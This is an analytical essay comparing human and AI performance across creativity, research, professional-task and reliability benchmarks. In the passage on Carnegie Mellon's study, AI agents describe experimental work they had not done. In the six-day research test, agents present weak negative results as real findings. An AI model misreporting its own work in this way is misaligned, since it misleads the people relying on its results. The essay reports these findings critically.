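The 0.097 is calculated from the published averages and effect size. If AI and human scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the average AI idea scores higher than about 93% of human ideas, and a randomly chosen AI idea beats a randomly chosen human one about 86% of the time. Novelty accounts for almost all of the gap, because the difference in usefulness is small enough to be due to chance.

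Comparing the best ideas exaggerates the AI teams' lead, because they had 13 times as many attempts. Comparing the top 5% of each side's ideas is fairer, and the AI teams led there too.

Teamwork explains less of the result than the paper's title suggests, because single AI agents also scored far above the human teams, between 0.253 and 0.306. The best discussion arrangement raised GPT-4.1's score from 0.253 to 0.298, but the researchers identified that arrangement after seeing the results, which tends to overstate the gain. GPT-4.1 teams that skipped the discussion scored 0.212, lower than a single agent. For o3 with high reasoning effort, how the team held its discussion made little difference.

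Neither side benefited from larger teams. Human teams of six scored slightly lower than teams of three, perhaps because of process loss, though the difference could be due to chance.

The human teams could probably have done better. More than half of the participants were students, and everyone received £15 for about an hour, apparently with no bonus for a good idea. Twelve minutes is a short time to invent a solution to plastic waste. According to C2D3's *AI teams significantly outperform human teams at creative problem-solving*, a summary from Cambridge, the researchers told the AI teams to follow a set discussion method because they need guidance on how to collaborate. Professional designers with a week and their own method would be much stronger competition. The AI teams might also score higher with newer models, since the ones tested were from 2025.

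Another reason for caution is that GPT-4.1 rewrote every idea in about 100 words before the judges saw it, to keep them from recognising AI writing by its style. This was sensible, but it may have padded a human team's short note or removed a detail that made it original. The judges could test for this by scoring a sample of the ideas in their original wording.

### Many different ideas

A Penn State experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Q&A* (McAuliffe, 2026), an interview the university published in December, two of the researchers describe how 68 pairs of people and 72 people with an AI chatbot took turns on creative tasks, which included thinking of unusual uses for a common object, such as a brick or a fork, and writing stories.

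The people with a chatbot produced about 12 uses per object, and the human pairs about 10. The AI system's ideas were longer, at 13 words compared with three, and looked more original until the researchers accounted for length. The human pairs' ideas differed more from one another, and this gap in variety grew as the task went on.

Adjusting for length may remove some real originality along with the wordiness. Asked for uses of a brick, someone might answer "as a doorstop" in three words, but "grind it into powder and mix with oil to make a rust-coloured paint" needs most of its 13 words to explain the idea. The evidence that human pairs produce more varied ideas is therefore firmer than the evidence that each idea is as original.

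According to the university's summary, the human pairs tended to be more creative. This doesn't contradict Hu and colleagues' findings, because the studies made different comparisons. The Cambridge study compared the quality of single proposals, and its AI teams worked without people, while the Penn State study measured how varied a set of ideas was, and every team included at least one person.

An AI system can produce good ideas but little variety across teams. Suppose 20 AI teams each choose one idea at random from the same five good ones, while 20 human teams each choose one from 50 weaker ones. The AI teams will produce about five different ideas, and the human teams about 17. A city that wants one plan to reduce plastic waste would do better to ask the AI teams, but it might prefer the human teams if it wants many approaches to try in different neighbourhoods.

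The chatbot also seems to have affected its human partners. People who worked with AI contributed less varied ideas of their own than people who worked with another person. Clin Lai, one of the researchers, suggests that participants may have been less engaged when their partner was a chatbot.

### Replacing a teammate with AI

Mixed teams did badly in the two cooperative games. In Overcooked, mixed teams with the AI player at full speed delivered only 13% as many soups as the better of the human-only and AI-only teams. Slowing the AI player to human pace raised this to 75%. The AI player had trained only with partners that acted as often as it did, which may explain why it did so badly with slower ones.

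Skillprint played 128 games with mixed teams of people and AI but doesn't publish their win rate. It reports that people waited longer, communicated more and fell more often when they played with AI than when they played only with other people. Teams of two people and one agent did better when a person directed the strategy.

These results fit earlier research in which human–AI teams did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. A reanalysis that the Max Planck Institute for Human Development described in October 2026, in *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, suggests that this conclusion was too pessimistic. Practice might improve the results. Human–AI teams can also do well when the work divides easily, as teams with AI agents did on average in the NeuroGrid hacking contest.

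Ordinary office work may be closer to the hacking contest than to the games. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani, 2026) reports a preregistered field experiment on how AI affects performance, the sharing of expertise and social engagement at work. According to the 2025 working paper on the experiment, 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without a generative AI tool.

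Pairs without AI produced better proposals than individuals without it, by about 0.24 standard deviations. Individuals with AI beat individuals without it by about 0.37, so one person with AI did at least as well as two without it. Pairs with AI beat individuals without it by about 0.39, so a second person added almost nothing to average quality once AI was available. However, pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a proposal ranked in the top tenth.

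## Long realistic work and reliability on simple tasks

Most of the contests between people and AI systems set clear goals and gave people between a few minutes and a few days. Sceptics argue that this makes AI look more capable than it would be in real work. Real projects can last for weeks and leave much of the goal open, which should favour people. Real jobs also include many easy steps that people rarely get wrong, whereas a model that can prove a theorem may still miscount the cups in a photograph.

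### RE-Bench and the crossing curves

The best-known evidence that people outperform AI on longer work is *RE-Bench* (2024), by Wijk and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do unaided. It set seven machine learning engineering problems, such as making a training script run faster without changing what it does, and a program scored the solutions. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts, each working alone for eight hours. With a budget of two hours, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents.

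The curves cross because agents and human experts use time differently. An agent in 2024 could produce a working solution within minutes, but it soon ran out of new ideas and mostly used extra time to make more attempts of the same quality. An expert might spend the first two hours reading the code and then improve the solution steadily for the rest of the day.

Between two and 32 hours the time budget doubled four times, and the agents' advantage halved three times, from 4 to 0.5. If it shrank at a steady rate, the ratio of the agents' score to the experts' score after *t* hours was

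4 × (*t*/2)^(−3/4).

The ratio is 1.4 at eight hours and reaches 1, where the curves cross, at about 13 hours.

No expert worked on a problem for 32 hours, so the human score at that point combines several eight-hour attempts. It is closer to what four experts would achieve if each spent a day on the problem separately than to what one person would achieve in a week-long project. The AI systems also had several tries.

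Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison with 2026 models, but the human lead on such problems is probably gone. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists recent experiments in which agents beat expert results on tasks with a fixed score. In one, agents found faster ways to train a small language model. In another, they improved a method for using weaker models to train stronger ones. The agents' developers reported these results themselves, and each chose its own human comparison.

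### METR's time horizon

METR now summarises a model's ability to do long tasks in one number. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on software tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the models' success rates. A simple curve of this kind is

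*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time, 12-hour tasks 50% of the time and 48-hour tasks 20% of the time.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and the model may need only minutes for a task that takes a person all day. It also does not measure how often skilled people fail.

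METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated time horizons of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with about 12 hours, which is the latest value in the range METR considers reliable. In May, METR reported only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

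Estimates of long time horizons are unreliable because there are few very long tasks. Suppose METR had five tasks that take people 16 hours, and that *β*, the slope of the fitted success curve, is 1. A model that solves three of them would have an estimated horizon of 24 hours, and solving a fourth would raise it to 64 hours, so one lucky run can more than double the result. Adding longer tasks is expensive because skilled people have to do them first. At $100 an hour, timing three people on a single 40-hour task costs $12,000.

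Anthropic says the horizon doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 would have grown to nearly 70 hours by December, but no one has the tasks needed to check this. Even so, the human lead no longer looks safe at the task lengths where RE-Bench found it in 2024, at least on self-contained tasks that a program can mark. A new employee who takes 12 hours to do a self-contained task may need a month to learn enough about the company to choose the right task.

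### Six days on an open research question

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can do research without a score to measure their progress. They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so an AI agent could not look up the findings. The agent worked on each question and wrote its own paper. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed it as they would a conference submission.

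The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the best model the researchers had tried, in a harness called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional computing credits, and full web access.

| | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for data tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
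| Overall, out of 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewers' confidence, out of 5 | 4 | 5 |

The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to the authors' own. However, they tested their ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or generated, then presented weak negative results as real findings.

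The agents also failed to change course. Each dropped its most ambitious targets within the first ten hours and kept to the same broad approach afterwards, so an early mistake could spoil everything that depended on it. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, as instructed, and none recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The human authors made many of the same criticisms as the AI reviewers. The agents mostly responded to the reviews by adding caveats.

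Both agents finished with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although they could see their budgets and the researchers had encouraged them to use the money. A person with an unconvincing draft and $1,500 left would probably run another experiment. The agents' early finish resembles the flat part of the 2024 curve, where agents gained little from extra time.

The choice of model and harness explains little of this. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models but have not yet published results for any released since August.

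Two papers are a very small sample, since an agent that produced an acceptable paper 30% of the time would fail twice in a row 49% of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI agent had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues admit this but argue that the quality was poor enough to leave little doubt. They have released the reviews and the material from the paper that is now public so that other experts can judge.

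The human side is less well tested. The original authors had months, and the researchers chose these questions because the authors had already finished a paper on them, a selection effect like the one in First Proof. It isn't known how other researchers would have done in six days. The authors' papers were also submissions, and NeurIPS rejects many good ones. When two of the conference's committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the papers accepted by one would have been rejected by the other.

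Blind peer review would remove the authors' bias, but it makes cherry-picking easy. One of three papers by Sakana AI's *AI Scientist-v2* scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop in 2025, and the developers disclosed all three. A less open company could submit many papers and announce only the successes. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of ten is accepted is about 65%.

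### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, tested agents on a much wider range of work. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. The exam has 1,490 tasks from 55 fields, and about a tenth are public. In one task, the agent has to move a running cheetah from one video into footage of a different race, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out frame by frame and matching the colours.

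The agent has up to five hours to work on a virtual computer with the software that professionals use. A program checks the result against the expert's own version or a checklist. Many tasks have a condition that the result must meet to earn any credit. For instance, a plan for cutting a metal part scores zero if the cutting tool would hit something, however accurate the part would be. An agent passes only with full marks, but Sun and colleagues also report an average score that gives partial credit.

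| Group of public tasks | Tasks | Pass rate, Codex with GPT-5.5 | Average score, Codex with GPT-5.5 | Highest pass rate of any set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% | 38.1% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% | 23.6% |
| Last-Exam, the hardest | 38 | 0% | 11.2% | 2.6% |

Codex with GPT-5.5 had the highest overall pass rate, 24.0%. The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* (2026) was based on this result when it reported in July that AI models had scored below 25%. The 2.6% pass rate on the hardest tasks is one task out of 38, and the average across set-ups was below 1%.

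The "human level" headline is not based on a measured human score. Sun and colleagues' main results compare AI set-ups only with one another. People score 100% by construction, because experts had finished each project before it entered the exam. But each expert finished only their own project and had far longer than five hours. Another video editor given the cheetah task might not produce a flawless result in five hours.

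According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, Yiyou Sun told FrontierNews.ai that the researchers wanted the exam to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. The exam can show that agents still fail many professional tasks, but people would have to take it too to test whether agents surpass them.

Sun and colleagues classified the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 failed and found that about three quarters of the failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents often wrote a quick script instead of opening the specialist program that the job called for. Graphical software was the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, yet most agents used it much less than that. Choosing the right program is so habitual for experts that they may not write it down.

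### Newer scores on professional work

Scores have risen quickly since June. Snorkel AI, a data company that hosts a leaderboard for the exam, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 34.2% on the original version. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers a revised version with 122 public tasks and lists Gemini 4 Carbon first, having passed 56 tasks (45.9%). GPT-6.1 Terra, in fifth place, passed five fewer, so the order at the top could easily change in another run.

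Some of the rise from 24% to 46% comes from the change of test. GPT-6 Astra's 34.2% on the original 152 public tasks and its 42.6% on the revised 122 both equal 52 passes, so its pass rate rose by eight points with no additional passes. On the original version alone, the best score still rose from 24.0% to 38.2% in a few months. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gives GPT-6 Astra 59.3% on the exam, but that is probably the average score with partial credit.

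GPT-6 Astra also took only about 40 minutes per task on the revised version, and Gemini 4 Carbon took about 77. A project that takes a person days may therefore take a model little time, and agents may still have plenty of time left to check their results.

Scores are even lower on other tests of professional work. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of 91 tasks from multi-week office projects with thousands of files, such as emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. It often met the obvious requirements but missed details that depended on combining several files.

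Such low pass rates are partly due to all-or-nothing marking. A model that meets each of a task's 20 criteria 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets a perfect result only 12% of the time. Human experts would often fall short too. Those in the EuroExec study of business decisions met 94.9% of the points on checklists they had written themselves, and at that rate they would get a perfect result on a 20-point checklist about 35% of the time. A human professional might therefore fail most tasks on a test like AA-Briefcase and still do useful work.

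*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, November 2026) reports a best score of 12% across eleven valuable fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. Like the low scores on Humanity's Last Exam, this score can't show that people would do better.

For the Remote Labor Index, a test from October 2025, 40 judges decided whether AI work on freelance projects would satisfy a reasonable client, instead of scoring it against a checklist (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.8%. Both systems are well behind those of late 2026, so these figures are useful mainly as a baseline for measuring progress.

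### Individuals, teams and the missing comparison

GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in September 2025, does compare models directly with people. According to *ShellBench* (2026), experts choose between a model's work and that of a professional in one of 44 occupations without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model's work was as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. Even then, people had only a slight lead on tasks that took professionals hours or days.

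Almost all the human results in these tests come from individuals. RE-Bench tested experts one at a time, METR times individuals, and each project in Agents' Last Exam came from a practitioner's own work. The two research papers come closest to human team results, but the people who wrote them had months and the agents had six days.

This leaves out an important human advantage, because teams should help most on large projects. One researcher can run the experiments while another reads the literature and a third looks for flaws in the argument, a role the AI agents may have lacked. But teams also lose time to meetings and misunderstandings, so the benefit is not guaranteed.

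Kirgis and colleagues' method could measure this fairly cheaply. Three researchers who had not seen the original paper would get the same question, six days and computing budget as the agent, and the original authors would review both papers without knowing which was which. At eight hours a day and $100 an hour, the three researchers would cost $14,400, compared with the agent's $3,000. If the human team's paper also scored 1 or 2 out of 6, most of the apparent human lead would come from the months the original authors had.

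### Humanity's First Exam

A model that can solve an easy question may still get it wrong the next time. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind and other Google teams on 24 November, measured how often this happens. It tested 18 models on 544 short prompts, grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions.

In one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Other prompts test arithmetic, common sense, or whether the model can follow an instruction that goes against its usual behaviour. The models answered without tools or a harness.

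Pass@*k* and pass^*k* give very different scores for the same repeated tries. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* tries is right, and it follows Lorge and Solomon's formula for groups, with tries in place of people. Pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* tries are right. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass^*k* is *p*^*k*, the same as for a chain of *k* steps that must all succeed.

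Pass@*k* suits mathematics, where a proof checker can pick out a correct attempt. Pass^*k* is more relevant for an automatic system that reads thousands of invoices with no one to pick out the right reading.

| Right on each try | At least one of 4 right | All 4 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% | 19% |
| 97% | more than 99.99% | 89% | 61% |
| 99% | more than 99.99% | 96% | 85% |

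The top five models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. They scored 100% on the lenient family measure, which requires only one success in repeated tries. On the strict family measure, which requires every try across a family to succeed, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

A family of four prompts with four tries at each has 16 tries. (With only four tries per family, a model that is right 96% of the time could make errors in at most 16% of families, but one of the top five made errors in 19.5%.) If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. The actual average is 85.8%, so the errors must cluster. At 97% accuracy and that average, a model would give about 65 wrong answers in the whole exam, in only about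 19 of the 136 families.

The errors are easier to manage because they cluster in certain kinds of question, which users can learn to keep away from the model. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less on visual tasks than on text and symbols. A company would probably see far fewer errors using a model to read typed contracts than using it to count stock in photographs.

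### How steady people are on the same questions

Kelly and colleagues say that a majority of people can complete the tasks. Reviewers judged whether someone without special expertise could easily solve each original question, but the exam's headline results include no human pass rate, so the claim remains an assumption. The researchers also compare the models' errors with how difficult people find the questions, but to show that people are more consistent, a study would have to give them the same repeated attempts.

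By the formula, a person who answers 99% of such questions correctly, with random slips, would get all 16 tries in a family right only 85% of the time, about the same as the top five models. Someone who is right 98% of the time would manage 72%, and it is quite plausible that a bored person would miscount mugs in one picture out of 50. People's errors may also cluster in certain families, for example if someone is colour-blind, which would raise their score on the others.

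The question selection disadvantaged the models, though less than in Humanity's Last Exam. An original question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. A question that each model answers correctly 97% of the time would still pass this filter 46% of the time, because the five models make 20 tries in total. The filter mainly removed questions that models almost never miss, so everyday questions should produce fewer errors than this test does.

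Google says in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that frontier models have made significant progress on the exam over the past six months. It is collecting new questions from the public until 15 December and asks for ones that current models still get wrong. Scores on the updated exam may therefore fall even if the models improve, while the assumed human score will stay the same.

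A person who has counted the mugs once will remember the answer, so researchers could spread the four tries over several weeks or show each person new pictures of the same kind. They should also pay for accuracy and include a condition in which two people check each other's answers. If one person is right 98% of the time and a partner catches half of the mistakes, the pair is right 99% of the time, and the chance of getting every answer in a family right rises from 72% to 85%.

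## What a human or AI win implies about general capability

Some human scores are assumed rather than measured, as in Google's exam of easy questions. Even a measured score can turn into a much broader claim as others repeat it. In April 2026, several websites reported that human scientists were about twice as good as the best AI agents at complex research, based on a test that three PhD candidates took.

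### How one chart became a claim about science

*PaperArena* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 784 questions about AI research papers. Some require combining several papers or running code. One asks how fast a topic grew, which an agent can work out from a database of conference papers. The best system, in which a manager agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave subtasks to worker agents, answered 38.8% correctly. Three PhD candidates who had not helped write the questions answered 83.5% of a 200-question subset correctly.

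The gap is real on these questions. The subset had almost the same mix of easy, medium and hard questions as the full set (calculated from the published scores), and the lead was even larger on the hard ones, at 76% against 18%. But three people are a small sample of scientists, and they could use both Google and GPT-4o, so they were closer to AI-assisted workers than to scientists on their own.

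Stanford HAI charted the two scores in the AI Index 2026 and wrote that the best agents score about half of what PhD experts achieve "on end-to-end scientific research tasks". PaperArena's questions already have answers, so it leaves out most of a research project, such as choosing a question and designing an experiment. The same passage of the Index mentions BixBench, on which "frontier models" scored about 17%. Those models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and the passage gives no human score, so the "half" comparison is based only on PaperArena.

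Nicola Jones then covered the Index in a Nature news article headlined "Human scientists trounce the best AI agents on complex tasks". Her text, as reposted in JL (2026), *Science PhD's Double Outperformance of AI But Embrace It For Research*, attributes the finding to the Index and describes the humans as specialists with PhDs, although they were still PhD candidates. In the introduction, JL extends the lead to PhDs "in various sciences", although every paper in the test was about AI. Nature had published only a news article about Stanford HAI's summary of a preprint, but other sources presented it as a study. AESOP Academy, an education site, described "a new study published in Nature" that had tested whether people and agents could recover from unexpected complications, and PixelMind AI's *Nature Study* (2026) called it a landmark study.

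The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) covered the same Index but led with the opposite finding, that AI models now outperform human baselines on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reported both sides and gave the scores for GPQA, the test the science questions come from.

The last column below applies the Index's method, which gives AI scores as a percentage of the human baseline, to five of its results.

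| Test | Best AI score | Human score | AI as a share of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 93% | 81.2% | 115% |
| OSWorld, tasks on a computer | 66.3% | about 72% | about 92% |
| PHYBench, physics problems | 36.9% | 61.9% | 60% |
| ClockBench, reading analog clocks | 50.1% | 90.1% | 56% |
| PaperArena, questions across papers | 38.8% | 83.5% | 46% |

A writer can pick the row that supports their claim. Averaging doesn't prevent this, because the average also depends on which tests are included. It is 74% for all five tests and 89% without the last two.

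Percentages of the human baseline can also understate a model's lead. The model scored 115% of the baseline on GPQA, where a perfect score would be only 123%. The experts got 18.8% of the questions wrong and the model got 7% wrong, so the model made fewer than half as many mistakes.

### Six premises behind a general claim

Concluding that AI lacks a general ability because people beat it on one task requires six premises. Each is false, or at least doubtful, in one of the comparisons already described.

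1. The task measures the ability that the conclusion names. In EuroExec, the checklists partly measured whether an answer matched what the question's author had in mind.
2. The people tested represent the group that the conclusion names. The winner of the NeuroGrid hacking contest was the best of 958 human-only teams, and the typical human-only team did worse than the typical AI team.
3. The AI system was one of the strongest available and had a good harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another.
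4. The gap doesn't come from the format, the time limit or the choice of problems. In First Proof, the human side had a perfect score because the organisers accepted only problems that people had solved.
5. General capability requires the ability. Models sometimes miscount coffee mugs in a photograph, but a blind mathematician can't count them either, and nobody doubts her general intelligence.
6. The gap will last. On FrontierMath, the best model went from the bottom of the estimated human range to far above it in less than a year.

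The first four premises are enough to claim that a certain group of people is currently better than the best AI systems at a certain kind of work. A claim about general capability also needs the fifth, and turning that claim into a forecast needs the sixth.

Small doubts about each premise also add up. Someone who is 85% sure of each, and thinks they are independent, should be only 52% sure that the first four are all true and 38% sure of all six. If a premise is false, the conclusion could still be right for some other reason, but the contest would not be good evidence for it.

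The PaperArena headlines don't support conclusions about general capability, because the test covers a small part of research, the human group had three people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than a year old when the articles came out.

### The same argument for an AI win

TNW reports that OpenAI declared the "AGI era" based on GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do whatever people can. Inferring general capability from that score requires the same six premises.

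ARC Prize, which designed the games, describes their scope as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and goals that don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, so a win may not reflect general ability. The human baseline comes from members of the public, each playing alone, so beating it doesn't show that a model would beat a team of experts.

For an AI win to imply greater general capability, the people must also have had a good set-up. At the programming final, teams of three students shared one keyboard. The choice of problems can also favour AI, as it does with lists of open mathematical questions.

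The fifth premise has to be stronger for an AI win to establish general capability. The ability would have to be sufficient for general capability, or so closely tied to other abilities that a system with it almost certainly has the rest, whereas it only needs to be necessary for a human win to count against general capability. Driving requires good eyesight, for example, so failing an eye test rules out a licence, but passing one doesn't show that someone can drive.

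Finally, the win has to carry over to new tasks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra, 15 open scientific problems from specialists at US national laboratories, Inc. Russia reports. None of the 135 final papers met all the specialists' conditions, and about 114 failed a scientific integrity check, mostly because the agents described work they had not done. However, nobody gave the same problems to people, who might also have failed them.

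Human and AI wins are useful for different claims. If "general" means able to do everything people can, a single skill that a system really can't learn refutes the claim that it is general, but a single AI win can't prove it. A single win can prove a narrow ability, since a model that proves a difficult new theorem without help can prove theorems. A failure is weaker evidence against that ability, because the model may only have had a bad harness.

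### Whether a test measures what its name says

Psychologists call the first premise construct validity. A test has it if its scores reflect the ability it is meant to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in their 1955 paper *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

If a child who moved to the country last month gets a low score on an arithmetic test full of long word problems, the score may reflect her English more than her arithmetic. Her school could check by giving her the same sums as bare numbers. It could also check whether recent arrivals' scores agree with their mathematics marks from previous schools and predict how they do next year.

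AI tests need the same checks. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* describes a set of 1,125 questions that scientists based on 43 scenarios from their own projects. GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA but only 60–75% on these questions, depending on the field. It scored 85% at planning how to make a molecule from simpler ones, but 23% at working out a molecule's structure from laboratory spectra, so neither score measures general ability in chemistry. Without human scores on the same scenarios, we can't tell whether GPT-5 is worse than chemists at the second task.

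Whether AI or human research comes out ahead can depend on what researchers measure. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes 936 AI agents that each produced a study over 12 weeks, on broad themes chosen by people. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' studies scored higher for rigour and clarity, while the human preprints scored higher for novelty and significance. About 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or type of problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies.

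Kirgis and colleagues found nearly the reverse in their much smaller test. The reviewers gave one of the two AI papers three out of four for originality, and rejected both mainly because the experiments were poor. So AI could be behind at research because it lacks ideas or because it can't test them properly. The grading may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. In the larger one, language models rated the papers' novelty and significance from their text. The researchers found that reviews based on text alone missed errors in the agents' code, so an agent's experiments could look rigorous and still be wrong.

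The two rejected papers are too few to prove that AI isn't ready to replace scientists in original research, though that may well be true. Infobae presented them as proof in the headline of *Un estudio demostró que la IA no está lista para reemplazar a* (2026).

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* recommends tasks that draw out the behaviour people show in realistic situations, including ambiguous tasks that test designers often drop because human annotators disagree about them. It also warns that a task that is realistic for a person may not be realistic for an AI system. For example, an accountant normally edits a spreadsheet with a mouse, but an agent may be able to change the file directly. A test that forces the agent to use the mouse measures a skill it may never need.

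### The jagged frontier

Tests designed for people can leave out basic skills because human abilities tend to go together. Anyone who wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad can almost certainly read a clock. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold standard at the 2025 olympiad with 35 points out of 42, but the best model on ClockBench read analog clocks correctly only half the time.

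Stanford HAI calls this pattern "jagged intelligence". The closely related term "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023) by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, and refers to the boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks it does badly. The boundary is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides. The researchers ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 ordinary consulting tasks, consultants who used GPT-4 worked faster and produced better answers than those who didn't. On another task, which the researchers chose because it lay beyond the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

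The experiment compared people who used AI with people who didn't. It did not test AI alone, although many writers now use the term "frontier" when comparing people with AI-only systems. Its practical lesson was that users often can't tell which side of the frontier they are on.

In an extreme example that spread online in February 2026, people asked AI models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. According to R&D World, the company Opper put the question to 53 models, and 42 recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. Yubo Li and colleagues later found that in six open-source models, the short distance influenced the answer at least 8.7 times as strongly as the goal of washing the car. IBM Think argued that the question also contributed to the failure because it doesn't state what the person wants.

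AI abilities look uneven because people judge them against their own, and human abilities would look just as uneven judged against an AI's. Most people can read a clock but can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads or remember a book word for word. This makes premise five hard to settle, since clock reading may be no more essential to general capability than ten-digit multiplication. Because the two sets of abilities differ, a high score on one test also predicts a model's performance on the next less reliably than it would a person's.

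### What ARC scores show, according to ARC Prize

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. He distinguished this from skill at a particular task. A system can become skilled at chess by training on enough games, so a win at chess shows little about how it would cope with an unfamiliar game. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes ARC as a measure of a core aspect of intelligence, generalising to new tasks from a few examples.

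ARC Prize uses its benchmarks to measure what it calls the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. On this reading, a low score shows that a gap exists, while a high score shows only that this particular gap has closed. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, the foundation wrote that saturating the benchmark would not be proof of AGI. After GPT-6 Astra did so, the foundation called the result a step change and meaningful progress, but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." OpenAI's launch page quoted only praise from Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, including his description of the model as the best the foundation had ever tested.

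ARC Prize published the caveat at launch, and it is hard to see how 55 small games could settle whether a model can do everything people can. Critics could object that no model can ever meet a standard like this, because the foundation replaces each benchmark once models pass it. That objection would be serious if the foundation had added the caveat after seeing Astra's score.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can", but the definition doesn't specify which resource should be used to measure efficiency. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used about half as many actions as the human baseline, but the run cost about $315 per game, far more than a human tester. ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity to run a tester's brain for one game would cost about 0.067 cents, which would make Astra about 470,000 times as expensive. That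 comparison is lopsided because OpenAI's prices also cover chips and staff. The run was more efficient than people in actions but less efficient in money, so people on both sides of a disagreement about Astra can cite the definition.

### Marcus and LeCun on missing abilities

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) that deep learning would not produce robust intelligence on its own. He proposed combining it with explicit symbols, stored knowledge and internal models of the world, so that a system could reason reliably about situations unlike its training data. On this view, one would expect the car wash answers from a system that has learned which words go with short distances but doesn't keep track of where the car is.

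Some newer evidence supports his proposal. In Guo and colleagues' puzzles, models did far better when they could use a program, which works with symbols, for the exact tracking. ARC Prize also saw GPT-6 Astra turn the games into logical rules and a compact notation of its own.

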